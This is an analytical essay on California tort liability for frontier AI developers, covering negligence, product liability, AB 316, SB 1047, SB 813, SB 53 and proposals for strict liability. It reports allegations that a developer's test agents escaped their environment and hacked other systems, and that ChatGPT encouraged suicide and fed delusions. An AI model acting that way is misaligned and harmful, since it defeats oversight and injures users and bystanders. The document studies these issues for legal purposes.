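# Tort Liability for Frontier AI Developers in California: The Legislative Debate and the Legal Scholarship

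## When is an AI developer liable under existing California law?

Tort law allows people to sue over harm caused by someone else's wrongdoing, other than a breach of contract. In the United States, judges developed most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. California's version matters for artificial intelligence because many frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are based there. Since 2024, the state's legislators have debated whether to expand, clarify or limit those companies' liability, in bills such as SB 1047 and SB 813. But AI companies already face liability under general rules, most of which predate computers.

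The central rule is section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872. It makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause on purpose or through negligence, or "want of ordinary care or skill". Ordinary care means the precautions that a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was real damage.

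Section 1714 contains no exception for software. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a committee staff report that guides legislators before they vote on a bill, includes an AI example from the staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee. In the example, a company sells navigation software for self-driving cars after skipping safety tests to save money. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian. Staff thought the pedestrian could win because the company owed a duty to the general public, a reasonable company would have tested for road closures, and the crash would not have happened without the faulty software.

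That case is fairly easy because the product caused the damage in ordinary use. Much of the worry about frontier models, however, is that people will use them to do harm deliberately.

### A criminal in the middle

Suppose a man talks a frontier model into helping him break into a chemical plant's control system. He opens a valve, releasing gas that injures people in nearby houses who have never used the model. The man has no money, so they sue the developer.

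Damage is the simplest element here and includes medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering. But in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state supreme court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas field recover in negligence for lost income alone, so a shop that had to close for a week, with no other loss, would probably get nothing.

Duty is harder to establish. Courts start from the general duty in section 1714 and make exceptions by weighing the factors in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), which include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct connects to it, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. However, California law imposes no general duty to protect others from third parties. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state supreme court confirmed that such a duty requires either a special relationship or some act by the defendant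 that increased the risk. The developer would argue that it only failed to stop a stranger's crime. The neighbors would answer that it built the tool and gave it to him. The neighbors seem to have the stronger argument, though a court could still make an exception on policy grounds.

To prove breach, the neighbors would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as testing the model for this kind of misuse, training it to refuse, or monitoring accounts for signs of an attack. Rivals' practices and the company's own safety policy would be relevant evidence. One bad answer would not be enough, because even a carefully trained model can occasionally comply with such a request.

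The claim is most likely to fail on causation, which has two parts. First, the neighbors must show that the developer's carelessness was a substantial factor in their injuries. If the man could have got the same help from a textbook, a search engine or another company's model, the developer will argue that its model made no difference. Second, a defendant can escape liability if there was an intervening cause, an independent force that breaks the causal link between the careless act and the injury. A deliberate crime, like the man's, is the standard example.

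A developer can be liable even when someone else uses its model to commit a crime. California courts ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and they draw on a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law. Under that rule, the crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A company that tests its models for help with cyberattacks and publishes the results has good evidence that it took care, but it has also shown that it foresaw the crime.

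Lawsuits over two mass shootings come close to the hypothetical. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument is harder to make about the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, if the plaintiffs can prove their facts. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province alleges in a California federal court that OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and that the company's leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist who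 learns that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Whether a chatbot company has a comparable relationship with its users is an open question.

California courts may never decide whether OpenAI is liable in the Tumbler Ridge cases. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits by victims and families, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Its lawyers argue that any such action belongs in British Columbia, according to Proctor (2026) in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

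If the neighbors in the hypothetical won, the jury would divide the fault between the developer and the criminal. Under Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, each defendant owes damages for pain and suffering only in proportion to its share of the fault, but any defendant can be made to pay all of the medical bills and lost wages. A developer with 20% of the fault would owe 20% of the damages for pain and suffering and could have to pay all of the medical bills and lost wages.

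### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection write in *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that courts apply it to certain products, owners of dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities. Of these, only the rules for products and abnormally dangerous activities could apply to an AI developer.

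Under product liability law, manufacturers and sellers are liable for injuries caused by defective products, and in California bystanders can sue as well as buyers. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can prove that a design is defective by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof would help plaintiffs a great deal against an AI company, which holds nearly all the evidence about how its model works. A plaintiff can also claim that the manufacturer failed to warn of a danger. All of these claims require proof of causation, so the neighbors of the chemical plant would still have to show that the developer is liable despite the criminal's role in their injuries.

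Plaintiffs suing under product liability law would also have to persuade a court that the model is a product. That law developed around tangible goods, and courts have excluded services and ideas from it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people nearly died after relying on a reference book to pick wild mushrooms. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the ideas in the book were not a product. But the court also noted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too. A chatbot resembles both software and a book, because it is engineered and its output is words.

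A mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, in Florida over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In a passage reproduced in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas", and that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's speech in any case. On May 21, 2025, the federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

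California judges do not have to follow that ruling, and it came before any trial, but it does suggest how a plaintiff should plead. If the neighbors complain that the model's answers contained dangerous information, their case resembles the one about the mushroom book, whereas a complaint that the developer shipped a safety filter that did not work is more like one about a car with bad brakes.

The nearest California precedents concern social media. In 2023 the Los Angeles judge overseeing the coordinated suits over young people's social media addiction dismissed the product liability claims but let negligence claims go ahead. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the verdict and urges California's courts to treat such features as products. Plaintiffs who cannot persuade a court that what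 harmed them is a product may still win in negligence, but they must prove carelessness.

An abnormally dangerous activity is an uncommon one that stays highly risky even when done carefully. Blasting is the standard example, and in *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948) the California Supreme Court added fumigation with a poisonous gas. Courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm is, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and its value to the community. Offering a chatbot to the public is hard to call uncommon. Testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off is a better candidate. Some legal scholars want courts to extend the category to frontier AI.

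To win punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant and deter others, a plaintiff must prove much more than negligence or a defect. Section 3294 of the Civil Code requires proof of "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than not. Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorized or ratified the wrong, or have knowingly kept on an unfit employee. Evidence that executives overruled their own safety staff would therefore help show both negligence and conscious disregard.

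When the victim has died, the availability of punitive damages also depends on the type of suit. Relatives who sue for their own loss in a wrongful death action generally cannot get punitive damages, but the estate can get them in a survival action, which continues the claim the victim would have had.

### The injury and death suits against OpenAI

Plaintiffs in California are now pleading most of these theories at once. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims: defective design and failure to warn, each brought as both strict product liability and negligence, along with unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action. The Raines rely on the consumer expectations test for their strict liability claims, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence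 Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

In February 2026 the San Francisco court brought twelve such cases together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases described in the lawyers' request for coordination were wrongful death claims, for people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of the eight relied on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law counts as evidence of carelessness. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that lawyers filed another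 four suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and expect them to join the group.

The California rulings on chatbots so far are preliminary. On April 13, 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, decided only that *Lyons v. OpenAI* could go ahead without waiting for a parallel state suit. Both suits arise from the same events, in which Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother and then himself. His estate's federal suit is about whether ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, while the state suit is about his mother's death, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The state suit is closer to the chemical plant because the victim was not the user.

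On the same day, state judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing in May. The man's former girlfriend had sued the company, alleging that he used ChatGPT to harass her and that it fed his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order gives her temporary protection and is not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

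Neither judge had to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused anyone's death. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defense

Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell that became law on October 13, 2025, added this section.

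In the California Assembly analysis, Judiciary Committee staff wrote that existing tort law ties responsibility to human action and excuses a defendant when an independent cause produced the harm. An AI system's decisions may not trace back to any human choice, so a company might argue that its own system was the independent cause. No statute addressed that argument, and courts would have had to resolve it through years of litigation.

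It is unclear how large this gap was. The staff described the autonomy defense as something courts weigh case by case, but on the same page they conceded that nobody had tested it and called the bill "largely preemptive". AI companies had instead invoked the First Amendment or Section 230 (the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post), or denied that the plaintiff had proved the elements of the claim. The best example that supporters could find came from Canada. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about a discount, the airline told a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about $812 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

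The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill 12–0 on March 25, 2025, with bipartisan support. TechNet, a network of technology executives, said that the bill would bar arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked creating strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that legislators were limiting what defendants could argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue, and predicted that the uncertainty would discourage investment.

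Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability, and that the opponents had not explained the benefit of letting a company blame its own tool. The staff were right that the bill does not create strict liability, because a plaintiff in a negligence case must still prove all four elements.

TechNet's objection about evidence was stronger. By the summer, it and the California Chamber of Commerce had narrowed their complaint to the risk that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The September 2 amendments addressed this concern almost word for word. A defendant keeps every other affirmative defense (a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it) and may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability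 and the comparative fault of anyone else. The Assembly then approved the final version 78–0, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 316* (2025).

The amendments leave judges a fine distinction to enforce. A developer can't argue that the AI caused the harm on its own, but can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the AI would do. A good defense lawyer will recast the first argument as the second. The law changes almost nothing in the chemical plant case, since the developer there would blame a human being. It has more effect when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, does damage that nobody asked for. AB 2575, a 2026 bill, proposed a similar rule for AI tools in clinical care.

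### The Attorney General's suit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that AI agents the company was testing had, acting on their own, escaped their test environment and broken into other organizations' computer systems. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he rejects the idea that the machines went "rogue" and argues that the main attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, with their safeguards off, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing his investigation.

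No court has ruled on these allegations. According to Bonta, OpenAI has said publicly that it monitors its models closely and tests them in secure environments, and that it did not learn it had lost control until the victim of the attack contacted it.

Bonta sues on behalf of the people of California under two statutes: the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. These are not negligence claims, though much of the language about foreseeable harm and missing precautions is similar. He asks for an injunction, a court order to change how the company operates, and for civil penalties, which under the Unfair Competition Law run up to $2,500 per violation and go to the government. He also wants abatement, an order to remove the hazard, which can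 be expensive. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order that made former makers of lead paint pay into a fund to remove it from older homes.

None of this compensates a victim. An organization that wanted OpenAI to pay for the damage to its systems would have to sue separately and prove that OpenAI's carelessness, or a defect in its product, caused that damage. Bonta does not have to prove an individual injury, only misleading or unlawful practices and a hazard to the public. It is uncertain whether he can invoke AB 316, because its ban on the autonomy defense is written for cases in which the AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the whole state.

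## How have California bills tried to change that liability?

California legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. SB 1047 would have let the state sue the developers of very large models for failing to take care. SB 813, as first written, would have protected developers from injured people's lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. Neither plan became law in that form. SB 53, which passed in 2025, requires developers to publish their safety plans but gives injured people no new right to sue.

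### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. According to Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, no model that large was yet public.

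The bill was about "critical harm", which it defined as one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime, such as one requiring intent or gross negligence, if a person did it;
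- other harms of comparable severity.

The model had to have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it, a phrase the bill left undefined. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The developer in the chemical plant case would make a similar argument, that the attacker could have got the same help from a textbook. The gas leak would have been a critical harm only if it had caused mass casualties or enormous damage.

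Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep the results, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

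Courts usually leave juries to apply "reasonable care" to the facts, but SB 1047 listed factors to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with an excellent protocol could still be found liable.

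Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, apart from employees seeking whistleblower protection. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, he could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. He could also seek a court order and damages, including punitive damages under the Civil Code section that governs them in private suits. The bill did not specify whether victims would receive any of the damages.

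The bill preserved all existing rights and remedies, so the plant's neighbors could still have sued the developer for negligence, whether or not the Attorney General also sued.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The bill began with a much more unusual standard. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains, the March version asked developers to decide, before training, whether they could make a "positive safety determination" by reasonably excluding the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Developers had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury or, if they could not make one, adopt a series of safeguards. A developer that made an honest mistake still counted as compliant if it promptly reported the error and stopped using the model until it met the other requirements.

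That version also required a new state agency to draft jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. Since the bill itself gave those people no right to sue, its drafters presumably expected them to sue under ordinary tort law.

By June, SB 1047 required a safety protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The July text added that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

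In August the standard changed from reasonable assurance to reasonable care. Reasonable assurance depends on how confident a developer can be in the result, so even a very careful company may be unable to provide it if nobody knows how to test for some danger. A company meets the reasonable care standard by doing everything a reasonable developer would do, even if its model later causes a disaster. Courts also have long experience applying reasonable care, whereas they would have had little tort law to draw on when enforcing reasonable assurance.

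The August amendments also made enforcement milder. Developers would sign a statement of compliance instead of certifying under penalty of perjury, and the amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed the certifications. The July text allowed penalties for any violation from 2026 onward, but the final text limited penalties against developers to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat, apart from separate penalties for mistreating whistleblowers. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, reported that several of the changes came from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and that they loosened legal liability.

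An earlier version of the list of considerations for judging care was meant for the jury instructions. In July, the staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee suggested that it might be more specific than necessary, and Wiener loosened it. In August, a similar list came back in the section on enforcement, where judges would have had to consider it.

### The Assembly Judiciary Committee's view of tort law

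The Assembly Judiciary Committee considered the bill on July 2, 2024. Committee staff noted that most of the bill fell outside the committee's jurisdiction, and their analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), has only a paragraph on private lawsuits. They observed that the bill created no private right of action, so injured people could not sue under it. But they thought existing law on personal injury and property damage "would seem flexible enough" for those people to recover. They wrote that, "at least in theory", a victim could already sue a developer who caused an injury negligently, recklessly or on purpose.

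The staff cautiously endorsed existing law but cited no AI case to support that view. Two groups that wanted changes to the bill, Oakland Privacy and the nonprofit Q8 Empowering Change, were less confident in existing law and asked for a private right of action. Oakland Privacy wanted a limited right for people harmed by critical safety incidents, and suggested that the state help them find expert witnesses. The final bill did not include a private right of action.

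At the hearing, Wiener used existing tort law to defend the bill. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he said that anyone harmed by a model, large or small, could already sue its developer, and that his bill was "profoundly more narrow" because only the Attorney General could enforce it. He said that if someone used a model to burn down a building, the owner could sue both the arsonist and the developer, and the courts would resolve the claims. He also said the bill was "not a strict liability law".

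Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce disagreed. She compared the bill to making engine designers certify that nobody could use their engines to build a dangerous car, and holding them automatically liable if somebody did. She argued that this would "upend traditional product liability law", under which the maker of a sound component is not usually responsible for what others build with it. Wiener replied that the state already expects engine manufacturers to follow safety procedures, even though drivers are responsible for their own misuse.

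Bennett was wrong about automatic liability. Even the July version of the bill required reasonable assurance and safeguards, and the Attorney General would have had to prove a violation. But her objection to holding developers responsible for strangers' misuse, which other opponents shared, still has some force. Y Combinator, a startup investor, argued that responsibility should rest with the people who abuse the tools. Under tort law, a jury can hold both a criminal and a careless company responsible, but how far a developer must go to stop criminals is one of the least settled questions in existing law. Wiener made it sound simpler than it is.

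Damon Connolly, a Democratic committee member, asked the opponents whether the state should rely on voluntary promises when the possible harms were catastrophic. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified against the bill, answered that the bill regulated hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to fund research on better tests first, and expected public pressure to make companies use them. His objection to the tests also bears on negligence, because a jury can hardly decide whether a company tested its model adequately if experts disagree on what counts as adequate.

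### The votes and the veto

The committee passed the bill 9–1. The Assembly approved it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy (2024).

Shortly before the Assembly vote, staff tried to calm the argument about liability by adding an assurance to their August 22 analysis that was not in the August 19 version. They wrote that the bill would not make developers strictly liable for what third parties did with their models or change the baseline rules of tort law. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still complained of "significant liability risks" for developers who failed to foresee and block other people's harmful uses.

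Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors". His veto message hardly mentions liability, so it gives little indication of whether he thought developers should owe a duty of reasonable care.

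### Did SB 1047 create new liability?

SB 1047 would have made developers liable to the state in new ways. A tort suit usually has to wait until someone has been hurt, but the bill would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a developer to hire an auditor or write a proper safety protocol before anything went wrong. The Attorney General could also have sought penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot collect under ordinary negligence law.

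SB 1047's duty of care was much less new, because Section 1714 already requires everyone to use ordinary care to avoid harm, whether small or catastrophic. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told the Judiciary Committee that the bill "clarifies and reinforces existing law", which fairly describes this part. It would mainly have clarified developers' duty regarding crimes by users. Courts disagree about when a company must protect people from a stranger's wrongdoing, and SB 1047 would have explicitly required developers to guard against it for critical harms.

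Private plaintiffs would probably have benefited too, even though they could not sue under the bill. A developer would have had to keep its test results for as long as the model was available and five years afterward, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would also have had to publish redacted versions of its safety protocol and audit reports. In the chemical plant case, those documents could have shown what the developer knew about attacks on industrial systems and what it decided to do about them. The neighbors might also have relied on negligence per se, as some plaintiffs now suing OpenAI do, and argued that by omitting a safeguard the developer broke a law meant to prevent this kind of attack. They would still have had to prove that the missing safeguard contributed to their injuries.

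On balance, the bill spelled out an existing duty for one class of extreme harms and added paperwork requirements and public enforcement. The staff correctly said that it left the rules of tort law unchanged, but they understated how much it would have helped people suing under those rules.

### SB 813 and the case against immunity

SB 1047 would have treated a good safety protocol as one piece of evidence among several. The March 26, 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 went much further. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarizes it as granting civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application that a "multistakeholder regulatory organization", a private body designated by the Attorney General, had certified.

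The immunity was an affirmative defense. A developer could defeat a claim by proving that its model was certified, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The plant's neighbors could have lost even if they showed that the developer's carelessness contributed to their injuries.

Supporters of certification point to a real problem with negligence law. A jury decides whether a developer was careful only after harm has occurred, so a developer preparing to release a model can't reliably predict whether a jury would find its tests adequate. A specialist body could tell developers in advance, and could update its standards faster than legislators could as the technology changes. Because certification was voluntary, protection from lawsuits also gave developers an incentive to accept outside scrutiny. Without such an incentive, the companies most in need of inspection might not seek certification.

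The Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care. Liability makes a company bear some of the cost of the injuries it causes, which gives it a reason to keep looking for dangers. With immunity, a company would look mostly to get and keep its certificate. Suppose the maker of a certified self-driving system learns that its cars sometimes misread road closures, but puts off the repair until the next update. If a car hits a pedestrian in the meantime, the pedestrian has a strong negligence claim under ordinary law. Under the March text, the certificate would defeat that claim unless the delay amounted to intentional misconduct, and most corporate carelessness does not.

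Immunity also relies heavily on the certifier's judgment. A certifier can miss a fault, and a model that was safe when inspected may become dangerous once people find new ways to use it. In either case, the injured person would bear the loss.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defense was unnecessary because courts can already weigh a company's compliance with standards. Its members earn their living from such lawsuits, but the legal point is sound. A developer sued for negligence can show the jury that it followed a respected standard, and the plaintiff can reply that the standard was too weak or that the company knew of a danger the standard did not cover. Existing law does not guarantee the developer that following the standard will be enough to avoid liability.

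In April 2025, McNerney agreed in the Senate Judiciary Committee to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had used due care. A court would assume that the developer had been careful until the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. The pedestrian in the self-driving case could then win by showing that the company knew about the fault and did not fix it.

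The presumption of care would protect developers much less than the March defense, which could have defeated both negligence and strict product liability claims. In a negligence case, the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption adds little beyond the weight that a jury might give to an official-sounding certificate. It would also do little against a strict product liability claim, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

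### SB 53 and the turn to transparency

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed the Senate 37–0 in its first vote there, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The law protects employees who report safety concerns. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 would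 have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm.

The law omits SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, which was the part of that bill closest to tort law. It also doesn't give accident victims a right to sue for damages. A company could comply with much of the statute by publishing a weak plan and following it.

That company could still lose a negligence case, because a jury may find that a reasonable developer would have done more. The plan, like published test results, could also be evidence of what the company foresaw, and the company's records could show whether it kept its promises.

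## Should AI developers face negligence or strict liability?

Legal scholars disagree about whether frontier AI developers should be liable only when they are careless (negligence) or even when they are not (strict liability).

### What the choice changes

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. A $30 million precaution would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $5 million. Because the precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent, a developer that omits it is not negligent under a simple cost-benefit test.

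The developer skips the precaution under either rule, because it would cost $30 million and save only $5 million in damages. The victims then bear the $10 million expected loss under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

But the two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release the model. Suppose the release would earn $8 million before any damages. Under negligence, the developer releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $2 million, so it holds the model back unless it can find a cheaper precaution. A $2 million precaution that halved the risk would leave it with an expected profit of $1 million.

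Holding the model back is the right result if the $8 million is most of the model's value to society. But if other people would gain another $20 million that the developer can't charge for, strict liability stops a release that would have done more good than harm.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants developers to pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he argues that negligence law puts too heavy a burden on victims, who must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries. Nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so there may be no such precaution. He adds that, under current law, deciding not to build or release a model does not count as a precaution. If so, a developer can't be found negligent for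 deciding to release a model.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, disagrees about the release decision. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. A jury could likewise decide that releasing a model was careless because the model's risks outweighed its benefits. Ramakrishnan seems right about the principle, but he accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them. A plaintiff who challenges the release itself also has a harder task than one who can point to a test the developer failed to run.

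Weil (2024) prefers to base strict liability on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* applies the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which requires only that the activity be uncommon and highly risky even when everyone involved is careful. Training a model with more than 10^26 calculations is certainly uncommon. Weil also thinks it is hard to deny that a system is highly risky if it could do over $500 million of damage and nobody knows how to make it safe.

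The test assumes that everyone is being careful. It therefore fits better when a model does damage on its own than in the chemical plant example, where the man who opens the valve is not being careful. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to users. Powerful models may also become too common for the doctrine to apply as more companies learn to build them.

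Courts would also have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid unaided might qualify, but it is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would. Ramakrishnan argues that a judge could draw the line only by asking how much risk each capability adds and how good the reasons for releasing it are, which courts already do in negligence cases. California's judges, who also weigh an activity's value to the community, seem unlikely to impose strict liability without legislation.

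### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Strict liability by itself does little to reduce the worst risks. Suppose the same release also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion, a hundred times the expected loss from the smaller accident. But no developer could pay $10 trillion, and a sufficiently bad catastrophe might leave no courts to order payment.

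Ordinary damages would therefore give the developer too little reason to be careful. Suppose the developer is worth $50 billion and the $30 million precaution would halve the risk of the catastrophe as well as the accident. Omitting the precaution would then be clearly negligent, because the precaution would prevent over $500 million in expected harm. But the developer would expect to lose only $15 million by omitting it: $10 million in damages for the accident and $5 million from the small chance of losing everything in the catastrophe.

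Weil would have courts charge for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller, related accident happens. The charge would take the form of punitive damages, but plaintiffs would not have to prove malice or recklessness. His formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), is:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes that no court could compensate, which is $1 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, or $1 billion if all victims sue together. CT is the total compensable harm expected from the release, which is $10 million. EP measures how much the precautions against this injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable harms. With only one kind of accident, EP and EA are equal and cancel out.

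The punitive damages come to $100 billion, which is also the $1 billion expected loss divided by the 1% chance of the accident. The developer then has a 1% chance of paying $100 billion, so its expected payment equals the $1 billion expected loss it created. If it could pay such an award, the $30 million precaution would be well worth its cost.

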